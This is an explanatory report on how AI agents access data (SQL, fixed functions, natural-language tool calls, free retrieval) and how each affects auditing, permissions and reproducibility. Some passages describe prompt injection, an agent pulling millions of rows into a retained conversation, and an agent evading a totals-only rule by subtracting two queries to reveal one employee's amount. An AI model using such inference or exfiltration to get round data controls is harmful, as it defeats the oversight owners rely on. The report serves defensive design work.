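# Structured queries versus free-form retrieval as an auditable data interface for AI agents

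## How AI agents reach data and what an audit asks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Much of the information it needs is stored outside the model, for example in a sales database or a folder of contracts, and the agent has to fetch it through an interface. The interface affects what others can later find out about the agent's work. One option is to make the agent write every request in a formal language such as SQL, the standard language for querying databases. People who build these systems disagree about whether this requirement makes an agent's use of information easier to audit, constrain and reproduce, and about how much it reduces the agent's capability.

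Agents access data in four main ways. One is a formal query, a request in a language with a fixed grammar and a defined meaning, which a machine can parse and check before running it. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool that runs any valid read-only SQL statement the agent sends.

A fixed function is an operation that a developer wrote in advance, and the agent may only fill in its parameters. The documentation page *postgres-sql* gives an example that looks up a flight. The developer writes the SQL, and the agent supplies an airline code and a flight number but cannot use them to name a different table or column. Developers want this when specific inputs must, in Google Cloud's words, "always produce the exact same output". The boundary between fixed functions and formal queries is somewhat blurred, since the same toolbox also has a variant in which the agent fills in the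 table name.

A natural-language tool call is a request in ordinary prose to another system, which determines how to get the data. Anthropic's *Databricks Genie* describes an example in which the model Claude sends a question to Genie, an analytics system from the data company Databricks. Genie searches the customer's data, writes SQL and returns an answer with links to its sources.

Free retrieval is open search over files or documents, in which the agent reads the results and works out the answer itself. It may use keywords, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or embedding search, which ranks passages by how closely numerical representations of their meaning match that of the query. Microsoft lists a ready-made server for embedding search on the Databricks platform.

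### Tables, queries and two kinds of record

A relational database keeps data in tables. Each row is one thing, such as an order, and each column is one fact about it. The schema is the description of the tables, their columns and the links between them. Take a small shop with two tables, orders and refunds:

| order_id | region | amount |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | North | 40 |
| o2 | North | 60 |
| o3 | South | 50 |

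| refund_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| r1 | o1 |
| r2 | o1 |
| r3 | o2 |
| r4 | o3 |

The order_id column in the second table links each refund to its order. Refunds r1 and r2 are part-refunds on the same order. A manager asks what North's refunded orders were worth. Two North orders, o1 and o2, have refunds, so the right answer is 40 + 60 = 100. The question is about the value of the orders, so o1 counts once however many part-refunds it has.

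In SQL, a correct query is:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
WHERE o.region = 'North'
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refunds AS r
              WHERE r.order_id = o.order_id);
```

The query keeps the orders from North, checks for each one whether at least one refund points to it, and adds up the amounts that remain. EXISTS is a yes-or-no test, so the second refund on o1 does not change the total.

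The query log is the data store's own record of which statements ran, when and under which identity. How much it holds is a matter of configuration. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, statement logging is off until an administrator turns it on, and by default each log line opens with only a time and a process number. With logging on for all statements, and with a fuller line format that PostgreSQL gives in its manual, the query above would leave something like this:

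```
2026-12-01 10:14:07.312 UTC [4182] shop_agent@shop/sales-bot
LOG:  statement: SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders AS o WHERE ...
```

The log entry starts with the time and the process number, followed by the database login, the database, the name that the connecting program gave itself, and the statement (cut short here). It doesn't include the answer, 100, or the manager's question or name. PostgreSQL can also write its log as a table with 26 columns, but none of them holds the returned rows or the request that led an agent to write the query.

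PostgreSQL's setting for logging all statements skips those with simple syntax errors, which a separate setting for failed statements can log. PostgreSQL also writes the log entry before it executes the statement, so an entry does not prove that the query succeeded. A user in a PostgreSQL mailing list thread hosted by Postgres Pro found this unclear enough to propose a warning in the manual.

According to the PostgreSQL company Crunchy Data, the standard log shows what the user requested, whereas the pgAudit extension focuses on what the database did to satisfy the request. An administrator can set pgAudit to log every table a statement touches, and the example would then leave entries for both orders and refunds. It still logs only what somebody has switched on. In the sample session in pgAudit's *Session Audit Logging*, a command that inserts a row is not logged, because the settings cover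 only reads and changes to table definitions.

The other record is the transcript, the agent's record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. For the shop, it would hold the manager's question, the SQL, the returned 100 and the agent's reply, including much that the query log leaves out. Whoever runs the agent keeps the transcript, and that may be a different company from the one that owns the data. An auditor with access to only one of the two records would miss part of what happened.

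### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach all four interfaces through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to offer tools to an agent. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*). By the release of its July 2026 version, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard for connecting agents to applications.

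An MCP server holds a list of tools. The agent's software, called the client, requests the list and receives each tool's name, a prose description and a machine-readable schema for its parameters. The model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, and the server returns a result.

None of this determines which kind of interface the agent gets. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, includes examples of a weather tool whose only parameter is the location and a tool named execute_sql whose main parameter is a string of SQL. Both conform to the standard. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, lets a customer put all four interfaces on a single MCP server: a tool that executes SQL, tools that wrap the customer's own functions, tools that take a question in prose, and a document search.

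So an auditor learns very little from knowing that an agent uses MCP. Explain Analyze's *Exposing Data to an Agent* calls a server that passes any SQL through to a production database "a wire, not a policy". Tianzhou (2026), in *MCP vs. CLI*, agrees that identity, masking of sensitive values, approval and audit all come from whatever is behind the protocol (Tianzhou writes for Bytebase, which sells such controls). Willison finds MCP tools easier to audit and control than an agent with a command line and open internet access, but that comparison does not help in choosing between MCP tools.

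The protocol does not guarantee a record either. Under its specification, servers must implement access controls, but clients only "should" log tool use for audit. Since July 2026 each request has identified the client, but the client in the published example is a program, "my-app" version 1.0, and no person is named. Whether a call is recorded can also depend on its route. Databricks offers two MCP addresses for running SQL, and the same agent could send the same query to either. Calls to one pass through the company's gateway, but calls to the other bypass it and so never appear in the gateway's tracing tables.

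### What an audit asks

To audit an agent's use of data is to examine it afterwards and check it against some standard. The word covers at least five separate questions, and they call for different evidence:

- Which data did the agent read? For the shop this might mean the names of two tables, or the exact rows, or the passages that a search returned.
- On whose authority did it act? There may be a database login, an agent using the login, and a person who gave the agent its task. If several agents share a login, Tianzhou points out, the database's logs cannot tell them apart. Separate logins identify the agent, but usually not the user or the workflow behind it.
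- Was the access within the rules? The answer depends on what the permissions were at that moment, and a list of statements does not include them.
- Does the answer follow from the data? This is a matter of provenance, an account of which source data an answer was derived from, and how.
- Can someone repeat the access and get the same result? If North takes another order tomorrow and refunds it, the same query will no longer return 100.

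Keeping an agent within limits, being able to examine what it did, and being able to reproduce what it did are three different things. If the shop's agent may read everything and the database logs every statement, the log is thorough but doesn't limit the agent. An agent with only one function, which returns one total, has very narrow access, but if logging is off, nobody can later establish from the database what it requested.

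Explain Analyze describes a more realistic scenario in which a system has some of these properties but not others. A marketing team asks an agent for the quarter's enterprise signups with their contacts. The agent writes a SELECT statement that returns 2.3 million rows, and it displays the first fifty. The rest have still left the database and are now in a conversation history that the model's provider keeps for thirty days. The connection stayed read-only throughout. The audit log also worked, but it contains only one call from one service account, with no prompt, agent or user attached, so an investigator could tell that a read took place but not who requested it.

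### One question through four interfaces

If the shop's agent writes the SQL query itself, the query log contains the line given earlier. An auditor can see the tables, the restriction to North and the login, but not the question, the person who asked it or the result. The missing result matters more for a long list of rows than for a single number, because the tool may not pass on everything the database returned. Google Cloud's read-only SQL tool truncates responses above 10 megabytes, and Snowflake's truncates them above 250 kilobytes. The log therefore does not show how many rows reached the agent.

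One question can also take many queries. Willison connected a blog's database to Claude through three MCP tools, one of which executes SQL, and asked what the blog's author had said recently about MCP. Claude ran seven queries to answer. A log in PostgreSQL's format would list seven statements, perhaps under one session number, but not the question they were run to answer.

With a fixed function, a developer at the shop has already written the same SQL, with a gap where the region goes. The agent calls `refunded_order_value(region = "North")`, the server fills the gap, and the database logs the statement and the value separately:

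```
LOG:  execute <unnamed>: SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders AS o
      WHERE o.region = $1 AND EXISTS ...
DETAIL:  Parameters: $1 = 'North'
```

PostgreSQL logs parameter values in full unless an administrator shortens them or turns them off, but pgAudit's sample entries end with "not logged" where the parameters would go. Without the value, an auditor could not tell a request about North from one about South. The database's entry also lacks the function's name. The transcript has the name and the argument, but not the SQL behind them. To know what the call did, an auditor needs the function's definition as it stood that day, which neither record normally contains.

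In a natural-language tool call, the agent sends a sentence such as "What were North's refunded orders worth?" to a second system, which interprets it. If that system writes and runs the same EXISTS query, the query log may look the same as in the first case, except that it lists the second system's program name instead of the agent's. The log doesn't contain the agent's sentence, so an auditor cannot compare what the agent asked for with how the second system interpreted it.

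The agent's transcript may not help much, since it holds only what the second system returned. Snowflake's documentation shows that this can vary even within one product. Its Analyst tool turns a question into SQL and returns the statement to the client, so the SQL is in the transcript. Its agent tool does the whole job and by default returns a compact subset of its output, so the SQL may not be in the transcript unless the client requests the full set.

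Free retrieval needs text to search, so suppose the shop also keeps a short document for each order and each refund, seven in all. The agent searches for "refunded orders North" and asks for the top five results. It has to find o1 and o2, at least one of the two refunds on o1, and the refund on o2. Then it has to read the documents to match refunds to orders and add 40 to 60. The query log of the orders database stays empty because no statement ran there. A search service may keep its own log (Snowflake's search tool returns a request number with its results), and an agent that searches from a command line may leave a shell history, as Tianzhou notes.

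The transcript is the most complete record here. It contains the search terms, the five retrieved documents and the reply of 100, but not the two documents that fell below the cut-off. The model did the matching and addition internally, so they appear in the transcript only if the agent wrote them out.

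## The case for formal queries and fixed functions

People who favour formal queries or fixed functions want certain steps, such as matching refunds to orders, to be stated outside the model in a form that a machine can check before the agent receives any data. They disagree about who should write these steps. Some would let the agent write any query it needs and have the database enforce rules on it. Others would let the agent choose only from operations that someone has already approved.

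### Letting the agent write the query

The argument for agent-written queries starts from SQL's closed grammar. A parser, which breaks a statement into its grammatical parts, either accepts a statement or rejects it, and an accepted statement has a definite structure. For the shop's query, the parser would produce a tree containing the two table names, the condition on the region and the sum. Ordinary software can check that tree and refuse any statement that changes data or touches, say, a payroll table, without guessing the agent's intent.

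*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) contrasts SQL injection with prompt injection. SQL injection, the older attack, hides commands in input such as a web form. Developers can stop it with syntactic remedies because a well-defined parser processes the SQL. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads as data ends up working as an instruction, and a language model has no comparably clear separation between the two.

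Agents can also use formal languages other than SQL. *SPA* (2026) describes a small language in which an agent writes its whole plan. A step can use earlier data only by naming it or picking out a part of it, and stored data can re-enter only through an explicit "retrieve" step. A checker can therefore use the plan's text alone to work out which data each step depends on.

Many rules, though, are about which rows are combined in a result, and a list of tables can't express them. Summers and colleagues, at Columbia University, propose data flow control, in which an administrator declares which rows may contribute to which results and the database applies the rule to every query. One of their sample rules withholds from members of the public any output row that draws on fewer than three distinct people. A similar rule for orders in the shop would withhold the total of 100, since only o1 and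 o2 contribute to it. To enforce the rule, software rewrites the agent's query so that it also counts the contributing orders and drops any result with too few. This check happens after the database reads the rows but before it releases the result.

The rewriting matters because it avoids having to record how every output row came about. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) reports that such recording adds anywhere from 20% extra time to a 10,000-fold slowdown, while the rewritten queries took almost no extra time on five database engines. Because engines reorder joins and sums for speed, the rules also had to give the same result however a query was run. A rule can therefore refer to the combinations of rows behind a result, but not to the order in which the engine combined them.

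An alternative that looks easier is to ask a second model whether a query is acceptable. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, tried this on 13 standard test queries with simple rules such as a cap on an average quantity. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of only 0.4 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models saw only the query and the first 100 result rows, which often aren't enough to work out an average over the contributing rows. But a judge outside the database will usually have the same limited information.

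Some rules need a judgement about meaning, such as whether a message contains private information. *Environment Steering* (2026), a follow-up to the Columbia work, lets a rule call a model only for that judgement and keeps the decision to apply the rule and the check on the data flow deterministic.

### One statement or many

Supporters also say that a single query replaces a long series of searches, as it does for the shop's question. Vendors have started to recommend SQL for their customers' agents for similar reasons. WorkOS's *Datadog* (2025) reports a talk in which Reilly Wood, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, explained why it chose SQL for its MCP server. According to NHI Mgmt Group, Datadog chose it because less material passes through the model and the data store computes the totals. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, says its SQL route cost about one-seventeenth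 as much on average in its own test.

In practice agents send many statements. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 model working on 22 tasks, twice each, for *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, a Berkeley paper on redesigning databases for agents. The model sent 12.67 SQL queries per run on average, and it attempted the whole question in only 1.26 of them. It used the rest to look at tables, sample columns or try out part of an answer. Every task spanned two databases, so the shop's question would probably need fewer queries. Still, an auditor reading such a log has to pick out the query that mattered from about a dozen.

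Banning the exploratory queries would make agents less successful. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, with two small models, success rates rose by 14% to 70% as the models made more attempts. Hints about where to find the relevant data, however, reduced the number of queries by 18%.

Liu and colleagues mainly want efficiency and say little about audit. They want agents to keep sending SQL but to attach a "brief", a note in ordinary language stating the query's purpose and how exact the answer must be. A stored brief would give an auditor the reason for a query, which the query log lacks. However, in their design an agent inside the database reads the brief and decides which queries to run and how precisely. The same SQL could get an exact answer on one occasion and an approximate one on another, which gives up much of what made formal queries attractive.

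### What the database adds, and where it stops

A conventional database engine is deterministic in that it applies the statement's defined meaning, and no model decides which rows satisfy a condition. Databases also come with decades of work on logging and permissions. Summers and colleagues point out that data validation and access control moved from individual applications into the database long ago, so that each application developer no longer had to rebuild them. They want rules for agents to move there too. Oracle similarly recommends that its customers have a model write the SQL and a separate server authorise and run it, while the source database applies its own permissions.

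The Columbia researchers acknowledge the limits of their approach. Summers writes that "correctness is not safety," because a query can match the user's intention exactly and still produce something the law forbids. The guarantee also covers only queries without features such as negation and recursion, so it covers the total for North's refunded orders but not the total for North's orders without a refund.

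The database also checks only one query at a time. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel reimbursement, then for the same total without one employee. Both queries satisfy a rule that only totals may leave the database, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the employee's amount. The database can't track results once they move into Python, files or prompts. Ang and colleagues plan research on extending the rules to those places.

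SQL also has no natural way to ask for passages that mean roughly the same as a phrase. Liu and colleagues propose adding similarity search to the database, while Ang and colleagues turn the text into tables first. In their example, an agent reads months of conversation between two people, designs tables for events and interests, and fills them in. A second agent can then query a table to find out what hobby one of them relaxes with. This approach was about as accurate as giving a leading model the full conversation, and used about a tenth of the text. But a model decides what goes into the tables, so if it misreads a conversation, a well-formed query would return the misreading.

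### Approving the operation in advance

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) argues against letting agents write SQL. The server "intentionally doesn't support NL2SQL", Microsoft's term for translating ordinary-language questions into SQL queries (also called text-to-SQL). Microsoft reasons that models do not give the same output every time and that complex queries, often the ones users hope to hand over, are the most likely to contain subtle errors. An earlier Microsoft post, *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026), calls the practice "the SQL injection of the agentic age".

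Google offers a tool for running arbitrary SQL but warns that such tools are typically safe only while a developer is watching, such as during prototyping. It recommends custom functions for production. Google and Microsoft are both recommending their own products, and Microsoft's announcement contains no error rates for either approach.

Databricks' *Structured retrieval AI agent tools* recommends fixed functions when a query has a known, fixed format, and the reasoning holds up reasonably well even without vendors' recommendations. The SQL inside a fixed function never changes, so a reviewer can read it once, see which tables it touches and test it on cases with known answers. Calls differ only in the values passed in, which can't alter the statement. If the agent calls `refunded_order_value` ten thousand times, the one review still applies. If the agent writes its own SQL, there may be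 ten thousand different statements, most of which no person will ever read.

The review can't cover which function the agent chooses or what values it fills in. It also goes out of date when somebody edits the function or starts using a column differently. A mistake the reviewer misses will affect every later call.

Microsoft's own server is a looser version of the pattern. It has seven general tools, for operations such as reading records or adding them up, and the agent fills in the table, the columns and the filter. A query builder then turns these parameters into SQL. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* says that the reading tool works on a single table or view and cannot join two tables. The adding-up tool likewise takes a single named source, so the shop's question is out of reach until a developer creates a view (a stored query that behaves like a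 table) of refunded orders. After that the agent could send:

```
aggregate_records(entity = "RefundedOrders", function = "sum",
                  field = "amount", filter = "region eq 'North'")
```

The difficult part of the question is now inside the view. If the developer built it with a plain join of orders to refunds, o1 would appear twice, and the agent would get 140 every time.

One of Microsoft's published examples shows how much depends on the model. The question is which customer was the most important by revenue "over the past 12 months", but the sample parameters filter for orders since 1 January 2025. Microsoft published the post on 2 March 2026, so the query covers fourteen months. The example is only an illustration, but no query builder would catch the error, because the parameters are valid and the SQL matches them.

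Companies can also skip the review to save work. Since version 2.0, the server can inspect the database each time it starts and build the list of available tables without anyone approving it. Microsoft presents this as an option for companies that are comfortable with "limited abstraction".

### How a semantic layer compiles a request

A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that ties business terms and metrics to tables and calculations. The agent asks for a metric by name, and software generates the SQL. A semantic layer needs fewer hand-written functions because one definition can serve many combinations of metric, grouping and filter.

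dbt Labs, for example, makes data-modelling software. To use it for the shop, somebody would first declare that order_id identifies exactly one row in orders but can occur many times in refunds. They would also declare region as a dimension, which is a column that queries can group or filter by. Then they would define a metric, refunded_order_value, as the sum of amounts over orders that have a refund.

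The agent's request contains only the metric's name and the filter "region is North". The engine, MetricFlow, looks up the definition and finds a route between the tables it needs. dbt Labs' *About MetricFlow* compares this to a map on which tables are places and the declared links are roads. MetricFlow then chooses the join types and writes the SQL. It uses the declarations to avoid a "fan-out", in which one row matches several others and produces duplicates, as happened in o1's faulty view. In its announcement of the open-source engine, dbt Labs says that people can inspect every generated query, including its joins and filters, and that this speeds up audits. This is a plausible marketing claim, but dbt Labs doesn't support it there with measurements.

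A semantic layer cannot answer questions that its definitions don't cover. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) of dbt Labs ran 11 questions about a fictional insurance company, 20 times each. Three of the questions needed joins that the semantic layer "cannot express", according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*. With both models in the main test, the semantic layer scored 0% on those three questions and 100% on the other eight. GPT-5.3 Codex answered the same three questions correctly every time when it wrote its own SQL.

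Ganz and Perigaud defend the semantic layer by arguing that a gap in it produces an error message, while a bad SQL query produces a plausible wrong number, a difference they call "everything" for a board meeting or an auditor. Their point about gaps is fair, but their claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data goes too far. The model still has to pick the right metric, and in a smaller comparison Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on questions the layer covered. They don't report whether the misses were error messages or wrong numbers.

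Ganz and Perigaud prompted a language model to close the gap with as few new definitions as possible. It wrote three new data models, and the semantic layer could then answer all 11 questions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026), written for the software company Bodo, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same questions and argues that modelling by hand isn't the only way to supply the missing information.

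That makes semantic layers easier to build, but it weakens the argument from review, which assumed that a person who knows the business had checked the definitions. A faulty definition would have shown up in the benchmark scores because the correct answers were known, whereas a company with a new question has no known answer to check against.

### A finance system designed for audit

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) applies declared structure to documents, which SQL and metrics don't normally cover. Lunyakin, an independent researcher, starts from the needs of corporate finance, where an answer is of little use if nobody can trace it to its sources. The framework uses an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. A fixed algorithm selects the evidence and the agent writes no query, so the design is closer to approved functions than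 to free-form SQL.

The system stores evidence in a graph that links each company to its filings, each filing to its pages, and each page to the evidence on it. For a question about Amazon's net income in fiscal 2019, the algorithm starts from the company, the concept "net income" and the year. It follows links outward, lowers the score at each step and rejects any evidence from another company. It then ranks what is left. Keyword similarity has the largest weight, 0.45, and the rest is split between the path through the graph and matches on concepts and periods. A language model is used only after the ranking, to read the top items and write an answer. The system saves the starting points, the links it followed and the reason for each acceptance or rejection.

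Lunyakin tested this with the small open model Qwen3-8B on 145 questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark based on real company reports. The comparison systems included BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, and a similar graph without the ontology. The structure did not improve accuracy. Under a strict automatic marker, the full system scored 11.0% and BM25 scored 11.7%, with the same result on 144 of the 145 questions.

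The full system did better on citations, with an F1 score of 0.515 against the correct sources, compared with 0.488 for the plain graph and 0.463 for BM25. The differences are statistically significant but small, and at 0.515 a reviewer would still find many citations wrong or missing. All the systems also searched only 189 pieces of evidence, which is far easier than searching whole filings.

The largest difference was in how often each system selected evidence about the wrong company. BM25 did so in 73 of 435 cases, and for the Amazon question it ranked a Nike filing first, although its answer was still correct. The full system never did so in 426 selections, but neither did the graph without the ontology, so the improvement came from the hard rule about companies rather than the ontology. Lunyakin accepts that an ordinary search engine could filter by company, and plans to test that. The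 system has no hard rule for the reporting year, only a bonus in the ranking, and on questions that named a year, about a fifth of its selections came from the wrong year.

Lunyakin, who argues that an audit must be able to find failures, also built an audit of the citation chains that counted failures as well as successes. The first run found some failures. Several pieces of evidence could share a link in the graph, but each link stored only one citation identifier, so a later record could overwrite an earlier one. The chain from company to page was still complete, but the identifier at the end could belong to different evidence. A check for completeness alone would have reported full success, and the defect would have gone into the paper's central claim. Lunyakin fixed the storage and reran the audit, which then found no failures.

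The audit still has some weaknesses. One of its checks confirms that the system recorded a path to each item, but doesn't retrace that path through the graph. The record also contains no individual reasons for leaving out evidence that was eligible but ranked too low.

### Who has to anticipate the question

Summers and colleagues object to predefined queries because developers would have to predict every piece of data that a future task might need. Microsoft would reply that someone should review an unpredicted query before it runs. Fixed functions require a developer to foresee what the agent will legitimately need, while data flow control requires an administrator to foresee what must not happen. People will usually notice and complain if a developer's oversight leaves the agent unable to answer, but an administrator's oversight lets through a query that should have failed, perhaps without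 anyone noticing.

Fixed functions suit routine questions where wrongly releasing data would be serious. They are much less help to an analyst who doesn't yet know what to ask. Microsoft acknowledges that joins "aren't an edge case" and directs users with complex questions to views and stored procedures, which someone has to write. Arcade's *Designing SQL Tools for AI Agents* recommends separate "operational" tools for narrow, known purposes and "exploratory" tools for reporting and unknown uses.

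Ganz and Perigaud reach a similar conclusion. They would use the semantic layer whenever it covers the question and let the model write SQL when it doesn't. This is sensible, but unanticipated questions are then answered with SQL that nobody has reviewed. A company that combines the two methods still needs rules in the database for the SQL the model writes.

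## The case for free retrieval with controls in the data store

If a company needs access rules in its database anyway, restricting how the agent asks for data may not add much. Supporters of free retrieval would let the agent search and read freely. They would keep the transcript as the record and leave permissions to the system that holds the data. Among them, search researchers and companies that build agents want open access because they think it gives better answers, while database makers want the controls in the database.

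### Information outside tables

Much of what an agent needs to know is in prose. The shop's refunds table shows that order o3 has a refund, but the reason is probably in an email from the customer, and no SQL query will find it unless someone has copied the email into the database. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software companies, had a related problem. Sumesh (2026) explains in *How we built a virtual filesystem for our Assistant* that the company's assistant could only retrieve passages that matched a question, so it got stuck when the answer was spread over several pages.

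The claim that most useful information is outside tables is harder to establish. Oracle says that "most high-value enterprise data resides within the database", but it sells databases and gives no figure. Its database can also hold embeddings of documents, so information can be in the database without being in an ordinary table. The case for free retrieval doesn't really depend on most useful information being outside tables, though, because an agent that can only query the orders and refunds tables can't read the customer's email, even if that email is the only thing that matters.

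### Room to notice a mistake

A search tool that returns only the five best matches also hides the rest from the agent. Suppose the refund on o2 ranks sixth in the shop's document search. The agent would count only o1 and answer 40, and nothing would suggest that a refund was missing. If the agent could open the folder, it could list the refunds, see that there are four, and read each one.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 830 difficult research questions over about 100,000 documents. It compared an agent that used embedding search with one that used shell commands such as grep, which prints the lines of a file that contain a given word or pattern. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shell agent was 80% accurate, compared with 69% for the embedding search agent, and cost about 30% less.

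The shell agent correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding agent didn't. On 142 of these, the embedding search had returned at least one relevant document, and on 59 it had returned all of them. So most of the improvement came from what the shell agent did after finding a document, such as searching inside it for a name or checking an exact phrase. This is decent evidence that open access helps a model check its work, although the embedding agent correctly answered 76 questions that the shell agent didn't. The experiment compares two ways of searching text, so it doesn't show that either is better than SQL.

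In a smaller test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4 nano, embedding search scored 45%, an agent that could only read files and run grep scored 61%, and an agent with a full shell scored 73%. A company wary of giving an agent a command line could therefore get more than half of the gain over embedding search with only file reading and grep.

### Vercel's rebuild of d0

Vercel, which hosts web applications, has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes how the company rebuilt the agent. The old version had 17 tools for jobs such as searching the schema, finding joins and checking syntax. Vercel's engineers decided that they were "doing the model's thinking for it" and removed nearly all of the tools.

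The new version has two tools. One runs shell commands in an isolated environment that contains the files of Vercel's semantic layer, and the other runs SQL. The agent searches the files with grep, reads the relevant definitions and writes its own query. Vercel compared the two versions on five queries, and its published code for both names the same model, Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Old version | New version |
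|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens (pieces of text processed) | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

Vercel reports a 37% reduction in tokens. Five queries are far too few to establish a success rate, since the rise from 80% to 100% comes from a single query. The old version's worst case ran for 724 seconds before failing, which probably explains much of the difference in average time. The step counts are also inconsistent, because that worst case alone took 100 steps, while five queries averaging 12 steps would total only 60.

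The rebuild is stronger evidence for free exploration of documentation than for free access to data. In the published design, the shell works on the semantic-layer files, and the agent still has to use the SQL tool to query the data. The final query is therefore a formal statement that a database can check and log. The transcript may be more useful than before, because it shows which definitions the agent read before writing the query.

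One drawback is that d0's agent only reads the declared links between tables as documentation, so it could still write the join that returns 140 for the shop. dbt Labs' engine applies those links itself. Vercel acknowledges that its approach worked only because its files were already clear and consistent, and warns that with undocumented joins, file access would just produce "faster bad queries".

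### The search history as a record

Free retrieval can also leave a record that is easy to read. Vercel's *Build knowledge agents without embeddings* gives the example of an agent that answers a question wrongly. A developer opens the transcript and sees that the agent searched a folder for "pricing", opened a file about the enterprise plan and used the wrong section. The developer can then correct the file or change how the agent searches. Someone who doesn't know SQL could follow most of this transcript, but not most of a long query with several joins.

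The transcript is better evidence of the agent's steps than of its reasons. It shows which file the agent opened, but not necessarily why the agent chose it. In the shop's document search, it also doesn't necessarily show how the agent did the matching and addition, which would have been explicit in an SQL query.

Long searches cause a more practical problem, because the agents that Li and colleagues tested can produce more text than a model can hold at once, and the software around the model discards some of it. In one configuration, once the accumulated results pass 240,000 characters, the software replaces all but the most recent 12 turns of results with placeholders. Another configuration can also substitute a summary written by a model. A company therefore has to save each result as it arrives, since auditors who have only the conversation as it stood at the end won't see much of what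 the agent read.

### Keyword matches and embedding scores

The argument from readable records applies much better to keyword and shell search than to embedding search. If an agent runs grep for "refund", every line returned contains that word, and an auditor can confirm this by looking. Keyword ranking is more complicated but can still be explained. BM25 scores a document mainly by how often the search words occur in it and how rare they are elsewhere. The search engine Elasticsearch can show how it calculated the score for any result, as Opster's *Elasticsearch Explain API* (2023) describes.

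The same explanation function can be nearly useless for embedding search. In the Elastic forum thread *KNN _score not lining up with similarity filter*, a user had set a minimum similarity of 0.85 and didn't understand why the lowest result scored 0.925. Elasticsearch's explanation contained only the score, the phrase "within top k documents" and an empty list of details. It left out the probable cause, which is a simple conversion. Elasticsearch normally adds one to this kind of similarity and halves the result, which turns 0.85 into 0.925.

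OpenSearch, another search engine, does better, returning a detailed score calculation with one of its embedding components, though not with another. But an auditor couldn't tell even from a full calculation which part of a passage's meaning made it rank highly, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no agreed meaning. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) calls this a "fundamental limitation". It tries to reduce the problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that break each embedding into a small number of learned features, and then generates a written description of each feature. *Xetrieval* (2026) reports that this can miss things that affect the ranking, such as a document's central message, and adds further descriptions of each document to bring them out. These methods could help an investigator, but they give an after-the-fact interpretation of the ranking, which could be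 wrong.

Vercel makes the same complaint with an example in which the wrong passage scores 0.82 and the right one 0.79. It also says developers often don't know which passage the system retrieved, but that is a failure of logging, since any embedding search can record the passages it returned and their scores. Such a record still wouldn't show why one passage ranked above another. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) likewise calls embedding search "less transparent" and recommends starting with file search, then adding embeddings only if an agent needs faster results or more variety.

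Grep still requires a judgement about meaning. Li and colleagues say that their design moves this judgement from the search index to the model. The model has to guess which words the relevant document uses, and that choice can be as hard to explain as an embedding score.

Grep and embedding search also fail differently. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) reports that grep finds nothing if the agent never guesses a distinctive word, while embedding search tends to return passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. An auditor can see that a search for "refund" returned nothing and try "money back" instead, but it is harder to notice that a plausible passage lacks the answer.

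Some systems combine embedding search with exact search. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), embedding search first picks a set of documents and saves their names in a file, in order of relevance. The agent then runs an exact search over only those documents. An auditor could explain every match and, if the company kept the file, see which documents the agent had searched. But the reason for excluding any other document would still be an embedding score.

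### Controls beneath the agent

These records don't stop an agent from reading something it shouldn't. Supporters of free retrieval want to enforce permissions in or near the data store, so that the same limits apply whether a request arrives as SQL, a search or a plain-language question.

Mintlify's assistant combines free retrieval for the agent with structured, filtered queries to the database. The agent appears to have a shell and a folder of files, but Mintlify's software translates its commands into queries to the database that stores the documentation. At the start of a session, the software removes any page the user isn't allowed to see from the list of files, and it applies the same filter to every later query. For example, if a user isn't in the billing group, the billing page doesn't appear in the folder and the agent can't open it. Every attempt to write to a file returns an error.

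Mintlify's filter is in its application code, though, so another program with a login to the same database would need its own filter. Oracle argues for putting the rules in the database itself. Traditional applications often connect through one powerful account and use their own code to limit what each user may see. Oracle says this worked because developers wrote the queries in advance and could check them, which is close to the argument for fixed functions. An agent using the same account can write any query.

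Oracle's Deep Data Security passes the user's and the agent's identities to the database with each request. The database checks them and applies access rules to rows, columns or single cells. In Oracle's example, an employee, Emma, may see only her own personnel record. Her manager, Marvin, may also see the records of the people who report to him, but not their home addresses. An agent working for Marvin can retrieve only what Marvin may see, whatever query it writes.

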